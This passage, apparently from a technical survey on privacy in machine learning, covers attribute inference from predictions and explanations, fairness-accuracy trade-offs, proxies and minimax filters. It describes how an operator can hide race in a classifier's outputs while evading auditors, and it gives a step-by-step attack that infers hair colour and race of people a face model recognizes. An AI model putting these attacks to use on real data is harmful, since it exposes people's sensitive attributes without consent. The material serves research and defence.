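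A classifier that outputs more numbers can encode more information about a sensitive attribute. In one test, researchers tried to encode a person's race, one of five categories, in the outputs of a classifier that predicted which of two age groups the person belonged to. Race could be inferred correctly from an ordinary classifier's outputs 45% of the time. Training the classifier to encode race in its two logits raised this to 73% without reducing accuracy on age. Using its two scores instead raised it only to 54%, because the scores always add up to 1 and so amount to a single number. Reaching 72% with scores reduced accuracy on age from 83% to 66%. With five age groups, race could be inferred from the scores 70% of the time, and accuracy on age fell by less than two percentage points.

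The conclusion about ordinary classifiers needs some qualification. It concerned two-class outputs, whereas the outputs of an ordinary classifier for three hair colours revealed sex correctly 76% of the time, ten points better than always guessing "female". Hair colour is related to sex in these photographs, so that correlation may explain the result. But in the census data that Aalmoes and colleagues studied, the scores of ordinary two-class classifiers revealed more about sex than the true outcomes could. An ordinary score can therefore reveal more than the correlation between s and y would allow, although neither study found an ordinary classifier that revealed nearly as much as one deliberately trained to do so.

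*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* says that a prediction does not reveal unrelated attributes, provided that the output carries no signal about them. Users who don't trust the operator can't easily check that condition. Classifiers deliberately trained to reveal a sensitive attribute tend to give more uncertain outputs, which might alert an auditor, but Malekzadeh and colleagues found that an operator can correct for this by penalizing entropy during training. In a test with three age groups and three categories of race, an ordinary classifier's outputs had an average entropy of 0.48 bits. A classifier trained both to reveal race and to keep entropy low averaged 0.36 bits, and its logits still revealed race correctly 82% of the time.

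Removing part of the network did not reliably help either, because users could delete up to half of its weights without destroying the hidden signal. The signal also spread to new models. In another experiment, a user trained a smaller smile detector on their own unlabelled photographs to imitate the scores of the operator's classifier. The operator's classifier revealed sex 93% of the time and the user's copy 92%, although the user had never tried to predict sex.

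### Explanations released with a prediction

Explanations often give a number for each input attribute, showing how much it contributed to the prediction. For a linear model, a method called Integrated Gradients can compute the contribution of attribute i as:

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − mᵢ)

where wᵢ is the attribute's weight, xᵢ is the person's value and mᵢ is the average value. Suppose the lender uses group as an input, with A as 0 and B as 1, and gives it a weight of 0.6. The average is 0.5, so the explanation shows −0.3 for everyone in group A and +0.3 for everyone in group B. The score blends this contribution with all the others, but the explanation lists it separately.

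Anyone who knows the weights and averages can also rearrange the formula to xᵢ = mᵢ + φᵢ/wᵢ and recover every input whose weight is not zero. Oksuz and colleagues describe work by Toma and Kikuchi that recovers a person's inputs without error from a linear model's exact Shapley values, another common kind of explanation. Commercial services usually return approximations, which make recovery less precise, but Luo and colleagues still reconstructed private inputs from explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM tools. The person's record does not need to have been in the training data, so preventing memorization does not prevent this kind of recovery.

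Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tested how well such explanations reveal race and sex. They trained neural networks on four datasets, once with race and sex among the inputs and once without. They then trained attack models on the explanations and compared the results with those that Aalmoes and colleagues had reported for attacks on predictions. Their measure is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of people the attack places in a group who really belong to it, with recall, the share of the group that the attack finds. A perfect attack scores 1. These are the results for Integrated Gradients on three of the datasets:

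| Dataset and attribute | s as input: predictions | s as input: explanations | s removed: predictions | s removed: explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: race | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| COMPAS: sex | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Census: race | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Census: sex | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Credit cards: race | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Credit cards: sex | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

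When the model used race and sex, its explanations revealed both almost perfectly on the COMPAS dataset. The explanation's number for race was enough on its own to reveal race, with an F1 score of 0.99. On the credit card data, explanations revealed no more than predictions did.

Duddu and Boutet also conclude that removing race and sex from the inputs does not prevent the attack, since other attributes act as proxies, but their evidence for this is weaker. In a dataset that is 90% white, always guessing "white" gives an F1 score of about 0.95, slightly above the 0.94 the attack achieves from explanations. The attack does find a real signal for sex in the census data, where its precision is 79% and about 68% of the people are men. But that result corresponds to a balanced accuracy of roughly 68%, which Aalmoes and colleagues achieved from scores alone on similar census data.

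Duddu and Boutet argue that the models must have memorized something about the sensitive attribute s, because s had almost no correlation with the other attributes. But they averaged this correlation over all the attributes, and the average can be near zero even if one attribute is a strong proxy for s. They also found that giving the attack both predictions and explanations sometimes made it worse. For sex in the census data, the F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.69. Extra information can't weaken the best possible attack, so the drop reflects how they trained this one.

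Oksuz and colleagues recommend measuring what an explanation adds by running the same attack with and without it, changing nothing else. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that nobody had proposed a defence against this attack, but the 2026 survey by Oksuz and colleagues includes one that adds noise to explanations before they are released.

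### Attributes of the people a model can name

A face-recognition model has a class for each person it can identify, and its outputs can reveal what those people look like. They are the ones at risk, rather than the person in the photograph a user submits. For example, a smart-home device might recognize the residents of a house, and someone who has never seen them could query its model to learn their sex or racial appearance.

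Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Class Attribute Inference Attacks*, developed an attack of this kind. It relies on the model giving a person's class a higher logit when the submitted face shares an attribute with that person. To infer hair colour, the adversary:

1. Collects public photographs of other people.
2. Uses an image generator to make versions of each photograph that differ only in hair colour: black, blond, brown and gray.
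3. Discards photographs for which the edit failed.
4. Submits the rest to the model and records the logit for the person of interest.
5. Chooses the hair colour that tends to produce the highest logits.

The adversary needs the model's logits, but not a photograph of that person, their name, or access to the model's internals. A service that returned only the most likely name would therefore block this form of the attack.

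On models trained to recognize people in CelebA, the attack inferred sex and whether the person wore glasses with about 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% for racial appearance and about 82% for hair colour, each of which had four options. Blond hair was the hardest to identify, perhaps because it covers a wide range of shades.

Struppek and colleagues compared this with model inversion, in which an adversary who can see inside the model reconstructs a typical image of each person. Model inversion identified sex perfectly and was better at identifying hair colour, but worse at detecting glasses. *Robust Privacy* treats model inversion as a separate problem from attribute inference, because it reconstructs whole examples rather than one missing attribute, but Struppek and colleagues used the reconstructed faces to infer attributes.

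Adversarial training, which teaches a model to ignore small image changes designed to fool it, made this attack more effective. The attack's accuracy for sex rose from 93.1% to 96.6%, even though the model became about five points worse at recognizing people. Struppek and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a model rely more on features that are hard to alter with small changes, such as hair and eyes, which are closely tied to sensitive attributes. When they measured which parts of a face influenced the models, the adversarially trained one gave more weight to eyes and hair, while the ordinary one relied more on general areas of skin.

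## The accuracy that must be given up

If both groups repay equally often, a label can be perfectly accurate without revealing which group an applicant belongs to. If everyone in group B repays and everyone in group A defaults, a correct label reveals the group, and a label that hides the group is no better than a guess. Most real cases fall between these extremes, and the accuracy that must be given up to hide the group grows with g, the true gap between the groups' repayment rates.

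Much of the theory comes from research on fairness. If a released label has a demographic parity gap of d, the best attack that infers s from it has a balanced accuracy of (1 + d)/2, so theorems about how much accuracy is lost by enforcing demographic parity also apply to hiding s. Aalmoes and colleagues point out that protecting s in this way loses no more accuracy than fairness training already does.

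### The lower bound

As with the earlier upper bound on d, the starting point is that a group's error rate limits how far its share of positive labels can stray from the true share. Write r₀ and r₁ for the true shares, q₀ and q₁ for the label shares, and e₀ and e₁ for the error rates. Then:

g = |r₁ − r₀| ≤ |r₁ − q₁| + |q₁ − q₀| + |q₀ − r₀| ≤ e₁ + d + e₀

Rearranging gives the lower bound:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ g − d

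Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. It holds for every possible classifier because the proof depends only on the rates. It also means that at least one group has an error rate of at least (g − d)/2.

The bound counts both groups equally, whatever their sizes, so overall accuracy can be high even when a small group has a high error rate. Suppose 900 of the lender's 1,000 applicants belong to group B, and the lender hides group membership by raising group A's share of "repay" labels from 30% to 70%. This makes 40 labels wrong, so overall accuracy is 96%, but all 40 errors are among the 100 people in group A.

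### The lender's frontier

With two groups of 500, the bound limits the lender to 80% accuracy at zero leakage. A filter can reach that limit if it is given both the correct label and the applicant's group. It relabels 100 of the 350 defaulters in group A as "repay" and 100 of the 350 repayers in group B as "default". Half of each group now gets "repay", and 800 of the 1,000 labels are still correct. Making half as many changes leaves 90% of labels correct and lowers d to 0.2, which limits the best attack to 60% accuracy.

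A filter that receives only the correct label must apply the same rule to both groups. If it flips every label with probability q, accuracy falls to 1 − q and the gap between the groups shrinks to 0.4 × (1 − 2q). The gap closes completely only at q = 0.5, where the output is random and accuracy is 50%.

| Best attack on group | Accuracy if the filter knows the group | Accuracy if the filter sees only the correct label |
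|---|---|---|
| 50% (zero leakage) | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 75% |
| 70% (no filtering) | 100% | 100% |

The blind filter does worse because many of its changes cancel out. In group A, flipping labels at random turns some defaulters into repayers, which narrows the gap, but also turns some repayers into defaulters, which widens it. Of every 500 labels flipped in that group, 350 narrow the gap and 150 widen it. The blind filter therefore takes 2.5 points off the label's accuracy for each point it takes off the attack's accuracy, compared with one point for the filter that uses the group.

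*Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (Wang, Basciftci and Ishwar, 2017) derives both frontiers for a general version of this symmetrical case, and its formulas give the figures in the table. The paper's best group-aware filter changes only labels that fit the group's pattern, so a repayer in group A always keeps their label. At zero leakage, it flips two-sevenths of the labels that fit the pattern.

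No form of noise would let the blind filter hide group completely while keeping any information about repayment. Its output depends on group only through repayment, so if an output is more common among repayers than among defaulters, it is also more common in group B. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder, 2015) proved that whenever two yes-or-no attributes are related, a filter that sees only one of them must destroy all information about it to hide the other.

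The group-aware filter also lets the lender choose between kinds of error that overall accuracy doesn't distinguish. If both groups receive "repay" labels at the same rate, any rate from 30% to 70% produces 200 errors. At 70%, the errors are all loans to people in group A who will default, while at 30% they are all refusals of people in group B who would have repaid.

### Why a good filter may need to know s

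A lender may not know an applicant's group, or the law may forbid using it. The filter can still use features in x that hint at the group. Suppose the address suggests the right group 75% of the time, whether or not the applicant repays. A filter that receives the correct label and the address can change the label to "repay" for four-ninths of the defaulters whose address suggests A, and to "default" for four-ninths of the repayers whose address suggests B. Half of each group then gets "repay", and accuracy is 73%, compared with 80% for the group-aware filter and 50% for the blind filter.

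However, this protection is weaker than the group-aware kind. Among applicants whose address suggests A, 61% of group A and 83% of group B get the label "repay", so an adversary who knows the address still learns something about the applicant's group from the label. The group-aware filter leaves no such difference in this example.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved that the best predictor works in much the same way when it must satisfy demographic parity without using s directly. For two groups, and with accuracy measured by squared error, its output depends on only two quantities computed from x: the expected value of y, and an estimate of how strongly x indicates one group rather than the other, which it uses in place of s.

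As a result, features with no bearing on repayment can change an applicant's score simply because they are typical of one group. Within a group, someone more likely to repay can even get a lower score than someone less likely to. A filter that may use s avoids this. Divol and Gaucher restate an earlier theorem in which the best score depends on a person's percentile within their own group. If the 80th percentile is a score of 0.6 in group A and 0.9 in group B, and the groups are the same size, everyone at that percentile gets 0.75. The ranking within each group stays the same.

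Wang and colleagues prove that a filter loses nothing by ignoring s if everything linking s and y is a common component that can be determined from either one alone. For example, let s be a person's exact address and y be their district together with whether they repay. If the address reveals nothing more about repayment once the district is known, the filter already sees everything relevant in y. When the link doesn't take this form, a filter that knows s does strictly better by some measure of usefulness. The lender's data doesn't take this form, so the lender can hide ethnicity with the least loss of usefulness by first asking applicants for it.

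### The privacy funnel

Accuracy and the gap d suit yes-or-no labels. For outputs with many possible values, researchers often measure both usefulness and leakage as mutual information, in bits. Leakage is then I(s; ŷ), the average reduction in uncertainty about s from seeing ŷ, which is zero only if s and ŷ are independent. The lender's correct label carries 1 bit about repayment and 0.12 bits about group.

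Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, posed the choice of filter as an optimization problem. Among all filters that keep at least R bits about y, find the one that reveals least about s:

minimize I(s; ŷ) subject to I(y; ŷ) ≥ R

Asoodeh and colleagues study the same trade-off from the other side, with a cap ε on leakage:

maximize I(y; ŷ) subject to I(s; ŷ) ≤ ε

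In both versions the filter sees y but not s. Makhdoumi and colleagues justify measuring leakage in bits by proving that it limits how much any adversary with bounded losses can gain from seeing ŷ. If the adversary's loss never exceeds L, seeing ŷ improves its average result by at most 2√2 × L × √I(s; ŷ), with the information measured in natural units rather than bits. This bound is loose. For the lender's correct label, it allows an improvement of up to 81 percentage points in guessing the group, while the real improvement is 20.

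The funnel is also hard to solve, because the requirement to keep R bits about y makes the problem non-convex, so a search can end at a solution that is only locally best. Makhdoumi and colleagues propose a greedy method that starts by releasing y unchanged, then repeatedly merges the two output values whose merger most reduces information about s. It stops when any further merger would leave fewer than R bits about y. *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) applies neural networks to the problem for face recognition and allows other measures of loss in place of bits.

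Zero leakage can be compatible with a useful output, a situation that *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls perfect privacy. For a filter that sees only y, Asoodeh and colleagues give the exact condition: some mixture of y values must have the same make-up by s as a different mixture. This is always possible when y has more values than s. Suppose a third lender records late payment as a separate outcome:

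| | On time | Late | Default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 120 | 100 | 280 | 500 |
| Group B | 280 | 100 | 120 | 500 |

People who pay late are evenly split between the groups, and so are the other two categories combined. A filter that outputs only "late" or "not late" therefore reveals nothing about group, while conveying 0.72 of the 1.52 bits in the outcome. But the lender would have little use for it, despite the bits it conveys, because it doesn't separate the best customers from the worst.

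With zero leakage, such a filter can convey no more information about y than the uncertainty about y that remains once s is known. It reaches this limit only if its output and s together determine y exactly. *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (2026) characterizes the relationships between s and y for which this is possible. For the original lender's yes-or-no outcome, the limit is 0.88 bits, but a filter that receives only y conveys none. The group-aware filter with 80% accuracy conveys 0.28 bits about repayment and none about group.

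### Hiding s in the representation

Zhao and Gordon extended the lower bound from labels to representations. Let TV(z) be the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. A prediction layer can't make the groups easier to tell apart than they already are in z, so d is at most TV(z), and:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ g − TV(z)

If a developer makes z look identical in both groups, any classifier later built on z will therefore have errors that sum to at least g, even if nobody needed to protect that classifier.

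They tested the consequences on the Adult census data, with sex as s and an income of at least $50,000 as y. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women had such incomes, a true gap of 0.197. They trained one ordinary network and several others with a penalty for revealing sex in z:

| Weight of the penalty | Overall error | e₀ + e₁ | Gap d in the labels | Minimum errors from the bound, g − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
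| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

With a weight of 5, overall error rose by less than one percentage point, while the accuracy of the best possible attack on the label fell from 59% to 52%. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error for almost no further protection. Errors rose as the gap closed, and Zhao and Gordon take the results as confirmation of their theory. But the ordinary network's errors already summed to 0.275, above the bound's minimum of 0.197 at zero leakage, so the gap could have disappeared without any additional error and still satisfied the bound. The bound measures the accuracy lost to secrecy relative to a perfect classifier, so it is little help in predicting how much an imperfect one would lose.

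An imperfect classifier can lose less accuracy than a perfect one because some of its labels are already close to guesses. If an accurate score gives an applicant a 45% chance of repaying, changing the label from "default" to "repay" raises the chance of an error only from 45% to 55%. For an applicant with a 5% chance of repaying, the same change raises it from 5% to 95%. Relabeling the people closest to the threshold therefore closes the gap between groups with the least loss of accuracy, and this amounts to using a different threshold for each group. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) finds that such rules make up the whole frontier for a wide range of fairness measures and decision-makers' goals. The position of the frontier depends on the population and these goals, and not on whether the developer changes the data, the training or the outputs.

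### Estimating the frontier from data

Developers need to estimate the frontier to find out how much accuracy a particular task requires them to give up. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) distinguishes two frontiers. The label-space trade-off is the best that anyone could achieve with direct access to y and s, like the lender's 80%, 90% and 100%. The data-space trade-off is the best that a model can achieve from x. It can be much worse, because x may not determine y, and because removing the traces of s from x can also remove evidence about y. Hiding s can therefore reduce accuracy even when y and s are unrelated.

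Their method, U-FaTE, trains a network to produce a representation that depends strongly on y and weakly on s. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two aims. The researchers repeat the training for many values of λ, fit a classifier to each representation, and plot each classifier's accuracy against its gap.

Accuracy clearly fell when a model hid the combination of sex and age while predicting high cheekbones in CelebA photographs, and when a model hid age while predicting employment from US census records. For demographic parity, the two frontiers were up to about 20 percentage points of accuracy apart. On FairFace, predicting sex hardly conflicted with hiding race. U-FaTE reached 94.4% accuracy with a gap of about 3 points, while three earlier methods reached 91% to 93% with gaps of about 6, so much of their loss of accuracy was avoidable.

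Dehdashtian and colleagues also tested more than 1,000 publicly available image models. The most accurate ones on CelebA came close to the estimated frontier, but their demographic parity gaps exceeded 20 percentage points. On FairFace, a few models did better than the data-space estimate, which the researchers attribute to the models' additional training data. U-FaTE isn't guaranteed to find the best trade-off, so the estimated frontier could look worse than the true one. It could also look better, because the researchers used every available record for estimation without holding any back.

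A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds without losing accuracy, which is why they call equalized odds a more practical goal than demographic parity. Such a classifier can still leak s, as the lender's does, so their conclusion does not apply when the goal is secrecy.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, offer a method with firmer guarantees. It needs only each person's group and the true probability that y = 1 for someone with their characteristics, and never uses x itself. The method has four steps:

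1. Split the records in two, and use the first part to estimate each group's share of the population, π₀ and π₁.
2. Choose a price λ for the gap. If group 1 gets more positive labels, raise its threshold to 1/2 + λ/(2π₁) and lower the other group's to 1/2 − λ/(2π₀).
3. Apply these thresholds to the second part and calculate the gap and the expected error. A positive label for someone with probability c adds an expected error of 1 − c, and a negative label adds c.
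4. Repeat with other values of λ to trace the frontier.

The smaller group's threshold moves further because relabelling one person changes that group's rate by more. If group A is a tenth of the population, its threshold moves nine times as far as group B's.

For any fixed λ, the estimates converge on the true values as the number of records grows. This guarantee depends on having the true probabilities, which are seldom available. Sharma and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, on images labelled by many people, and on Adult, where they used the scores of a simple trained model in place of the true probabilities. The method's estimated frontier had lower error than those of the competing methods, except for one that calculates a different and more optimistic limit. The method covers only filters that have access to s, and the researchers leave group-blind filters to future work.

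Limited data also restricts how closely a developer can approach the fairness-accuracy frontier. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) derive worst-case limits for a given number of records. They find that the shortfall affects groups unequally, so it matters how many records come from each. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) presents a method intended to let a developer choose a different balance at prediction time, without retraining the model and with no more computation than running it once.

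### When the labels are biased

All these results measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, and the records may be unfair. Suppose that half of each group really repays, but the lender wrongly recorded 100 repayers in group A as defaulters and 100 defaulters in group B as repayers. The recorded repayment rates are then again 30% for A and 70% for B, and hiding the group appears to reduce accuracy from 100% to 80%.

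The effect on true accuracy depends on which labels the filter changes. If it changes exactly the 200 wrong ones, true accuracy rises from 80% to 100%. If it picks at random among the recorded defaulters in group A and the recorded repayers in group B, it still closes the gap that the wrong labels produced, but most of the labels it changes were correct. True accuracy then falls from 80% to 71%, a loss of about 9 points, compared with 20 when accuracy is measured against the records.

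*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) reports a similar pattern in simulated data, where the researchers knew both the biased labels and the truth. A model trained to be fair scored worse than an ordinary one against the biased labels, but the two were about equally useful when measured against the truth. The fair model also discriminated far less. It still fell short of the best possible fair policy.

In real data, the labels alone don't show how much of a gap between groups is bias. A difference in recorded loan defaults might partly reflect how strictly a lender treated each group. A difference in how often older and younger patients have a disease may be entirely real, and hiding age would then cause missed diagnoses. But an adversary can use a gap in the released labels to infer the sensitive attribute whether or not the labels are true.

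## Building the classifier on reduced data

The simplest filter is to delete the column that records s before training. Suppose the lender does this but keeps each applicant's district, and that 90% of group A live in the north and 90% of group B in the south. About 66% of southern applicants then repay, compared with 34% of northern ones. A classifier with no better predictor will label the south "repay" and the north "default". Anyone who sees the label can then infer the district and guess the applicant's group correctly 90% of the time.

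If the lender had kept the column, the best classifier would have labelled applicants by group. It would have predicted repayment with 70% accuracy and revealed every applicant's group. Deleting the column lowers accuracy to 66%, but the adversary then gets the group wrong for only one applicant in ten.

A proxy is a feature that stands in for the sensitive attribute s. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of names on a CV, which can reveal gender, and notes that a combination of features, such as a person's browsing history, can do the same.

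Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how accurately the sensitive attribute s can be predicted from the remaining columns. They used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. It can predict a column of a new table from example rows without further training. Across eight datasets, the model predicted s correctly for 64% to 91% of people. It reached 91% on a census task about public health insurance, where always guessing the larger group would be right about 58% of the time. But its 80% accuracy on a diabetes dataset was no better than always guessing the larger group.

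### Removing or altering proxies

Developers can delete the proxies as well, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression. They can also make a proxy coarser. If the lender replaces the district with a larger region that matches the applicant's group only 60% of the time, the label reveals the group 60% of the time and predicts repayment with 54% accuracy. Each ten-point drop in the attack's accuracy lowers the classifier's accuracy by four points. The loss would be greater for a feature such as income, which predicts repayment for reasons unrelated to the group.

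The length of a person's credit history helps to predict repayment but is also a proxy for age. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lending company Upstart, suggests trimming the values. For example, recording every history longer than 20 years as 20 would make the oldest applicants harder to pick out, while still separating new borrowers from established ones.

To find proxies, Sharma looks for any value or range of a feature in which one group is heavily concentrated. The test flags the feature if the group's share there reaches a threshold T:

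T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. For a group that makes up 20% of the population and a B of 19, T is 83%. A single fixed threshold would be uneven across groups, because a threshold of 95% requires a B of 19 for a group that is half the population but 614 for a group that is 3% of it.

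Correlation can miss such concentrations because it averages over everyone. In one of Sharma's simulations, a feature had a narrow range in which 91% of people belonged to the group, yet its correlation with group membership was only 0.02.

Sharma also proposes a way to keep part of a proxy's predictive value. A model called an adjuster computes a correction from the person's other features and adds it to the proxy. Training penalizes large corrections and any range of the adjusted feature in which the group is concentrated. The adjuster needs s only during training.

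Sharma tried this on Californian census records, using a classifier that predicted whether income was over $50,000. People who gave their race as "some other race" made up about 12% of the population but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Deleting education lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version of education reduced the group's highest concentration to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the AUC that deletion lost. Adding enough random noise to education to hide the group equally well removed nearly all its predictive value.

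Sharma measured only what the adjusted feature reveals by itself, so the result doesn't show that the classifier's outputs reveal less. Anyone who has the other features and the adjuster can recompute the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. A flexible classifier might learn to do much the same.

Testing features one at a time can also miss proxies that work only in combination. Suppose half of each group lives in the north and half in the south. In group A, all the northerners work nights and all the southerners work days, while in group B the shifts are reversed. Region and shift each reveal nothing about a person's group on their own, but together they identify it.

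Altering the features can even make s easier to infer. Kenfack and colleagues tested a common tool that shifts each feature by an amount that depends on the person's s, so that no feature is linearly correlated with s. Afterwards, TabPFN could predict s with 100% accuracy on all eight datasets. For example, if group A averages 1.0 children and group B averages 1.4, subtracting 0.4 from everyone in group B makes the averages equal. But it also gives people in group B values such as 0.6 and 1.6, which nobody in group A has. On a census income task, the tool nearly doubled the demographic parity gap in TabPFN's predictions.

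Kenfack and colleagues recommend shifting only the training examples and leaving new people's records unchanged. With this approach, TabPFN's accuracy in predicting s fell to around chance on most of the datasets. However, an adversary who trains on unaltered records can still predict s from the new records as accurately as before, because they contain the same information.

### Collecting less about each person

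European data protection law requires organizations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimization. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) survey ways to apply it in *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning*. Organizations can collect records from fewer people, which doesn't protect those who remain, or collect less about each person by omitting, coarsening or perturbing attributes. They warn that the number of attributes collected is a poor measure of privacy because it ignores correlations between them. For example, the lender could discard nine of ten features and still reveal an applicant's group if the remaining feature is the district.

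Attacks are a better measure of how much the reduced data reveals. *From Principle to Practice* (2023) searches for a way to coarsen data that keeps it useful for the task but reveals little to a range of simulated adversaries. Its method, Privacy-aware Tree, achieved the best results to date on several datasets.

An organization can also ask different people for different features at prediction time. According to *Data Minimization at Inference Time* (2023), some people may need to disclose as little as 10% of their information for a model to predict as accurately as it would with all of it. For example, a lender can skip the remaining questions if an applicant's income is so high that no answer to them could change the decision.

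The shorter form protects the applicant from an operator who would otherwise receive the full record, but not from someone who sees only the label. If the shorter form leads to the same label as the full one, the label reveals just as much about the sensitive attribute s.

### Releasing too few records

Clifton's proposal to release a sample too small to learn from aims at the adversary's training data instead. Clifton used results from learning theory to work out how small the sample must be. Let V be the VC dimension of the adversary's classifier, which in Clifton's examples is the number of separate rules it can contain. Suppose some set of these rules would predict s perfectly, and the sample has fewer than

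(V − 1) / (12ε)

records. Then there are populations for which the adversary has at least a one-in-ten chance of learning a classifier that is wrong about a fraction ε of people or more.

The proof constructs a population in which most people are of one common type and the rest are spread over V − 1 rare types. Each of the n records sampled has a 1/n chance of being of any given rare type, so on average the sample misses more than a third of the rare types. For people of the missing types, the adversary can do no better than guess s.

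The guarantee is weak in practice. With 121 rules and an ε of 5%, the limit is 200 records, but an adversary who is wrong about 5% of people has still learned a great deal. The result also proves only that some population is hard to learn, and the one the owner wants to protect may be much easier.

The limit depends heavily on how complicated the adversary's rules are. In Clifton's example of the secret aircraft, each record is one base's orders for a year. If the adversary looks for exact monthly patterns of fuel and food orders, there are 9¹² possibilities and the formula allows more than 50 billion records. If six broad patterns are enough, it allows one record. A related formula, for cases in which no perfect classifier exists, allows three records in the same example.

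Clifton concludes that safe samples usually contain tens or hundreds of records. That might be enough for a software developer who needs realistic test data, provided the owner counts repeated releases as one large sample, but it is seldom enough to train a useful classifier. An owner who trains on the full database and releases the model may reveal the pattern they tried to withhold. In Jayaraman and Evans's hospital experiment, adversaries with only 50 records of their own gained the most from access to the model's internals.

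### The minimax filter

A developer can train a filter instead of choosing by hand what to delete or coarsen. In *Minimax Filter*, Hamm (2017) proposes one that people run on their own data before sharing it. The developer trains it on public data, so it is meant to protect the people who use it later. The filter g, with parameters u, turns the input x into a shorter list of numbers, z = g(x; u). An analyst then predicts y from z, while an adversary tries to predict s from z.

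Let A(u, v) be the average loss of an adversary with parameters v, and U(u, w) the average loss of an analyst with parameters w. A lower loss means better predictions. The developer chooses u to make the following as small as possible:

ρ × min_w U(u, w) − min_v A(u, v)

The two minima evaluate each choice of u against the best available analyst and the best available adversary. The weight ρ sets how much the analyst's success matters relative to the adversary's failure. Without the first term, a filter that always output zero would be ideal. If nobody knows in advance how the data will be used, U can instead measure how well someone could reconstruct x from z.

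The training procedure alternates between the filter and its users:

1. Hold the filter fixed, and train the best adversary and the best analyst on its current output.
2. Hold both of them fixed, and find the small change to u that most improves the objective. Its direction is ∇ᵤA − ρ∇ᵤU, where ∇ᵤ is the gradient with respect to u.
3. Move u in that direction, choosing the step size by trial.
4. Repeat until progress slows, which took between 20 and 200 rounds in Hamm's experiments.

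Step 2 does not account for the adversary adapting to the new filter. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 justifies this for very small changes to the filter, if there is a single best adversary and a single best analyst. This condition holds for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with a standard penalty on large weights. It may not hold for neural networks, for which Hamm describes the procedure as a heuristic.

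An exact solution exists when the filter, adversary and analyst are all linear and their loss is squared error. The filter scores each direction in the data by how well that direction predicts s, minus ρ times how well it predicts y, and keeps the directions with the lowest scores.

Hamm also proves that a filter trained on enough records will do nearly as well on new people as the best possible filter of the same type. For linear filters and classifiers with limited weights and a logistic loss, the average difference in the objective is at most

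4(1 + ρ)r / √N

where N is the number of training records and r is the length of the longest record, treated as a vector. If r is 1, ρ is 10 and N is 1,740, as in one of the experiments, the bound is about 1.05. An adversary who assigns equal probability to two groups has a loss of only 0.69, and one who is always right and certain has a loss of 0. The bound therefore can't rule out a trained filter that reveals s completely when the ideal one would hide it. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 774,000 records.

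Even with unlimited data, the theorem guarantees only that the filter is close to the best of its type, and the best filter might still leak sensitive attributes. The guarantee holds on average, not for each individual. It covers only the type of adversary used in training and does not extend to attributes that people later consider sensitive.

Hamm tested the filter on three tasks:

| Data | Target attribute and accuracy without a filter | Sensitive attribute and accuracy without a filter | Chance level for the sensitive attribute |
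|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | Smiling: 90% | Gender: 90% | 50% |
| Recordings of speech | Happy or not: 84% | Which of 43 speakers: 62% | 2% |
| Smartphone motion sensors | Which of six activities: 97% | Which of 15 people: 70% | 7% |

In each task, the best minimax filter reduced the adversary's accuracy to close to chance with little loss of accuracy on the target. Principal component analysis, a standard way to shorten data without regard to s, still let the adversary identify gender about 80% of the time and the speaker about half the time. Adding enough noise to prevent this also ruined the predictions of y.

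In the speech and motion tasks, the people in the test data were also in the training data, so only the face task resembles a new user applying a ready-made filter. The face task used only 100 test images, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

The test adversary was logistic regression, the same type of model the filter had trained against. A filter can defeat a linear adversary by rearranging the information about s instead of removing it. A small neural network might still find that information, as one did for race in the chest X-ray models. Hamm didn't try a stronger adversary like this.

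### Choosing which records to train on

Developers can also keep the features unchanged and choose which people the classifier learns from. Kenfack and colleagues gave TabPFN only examples of people whose sensitive attribute s was hard to predict from their other features. On the Adult census data, this reduced the demographic parity gap from 17 points to 5.5, which lowers the accuracy of the best attack that guesses s from the predicted label from about 58% to 53%. Accuracy on income fell from 85.7% to 82.1%, partly because fewer examples remained.

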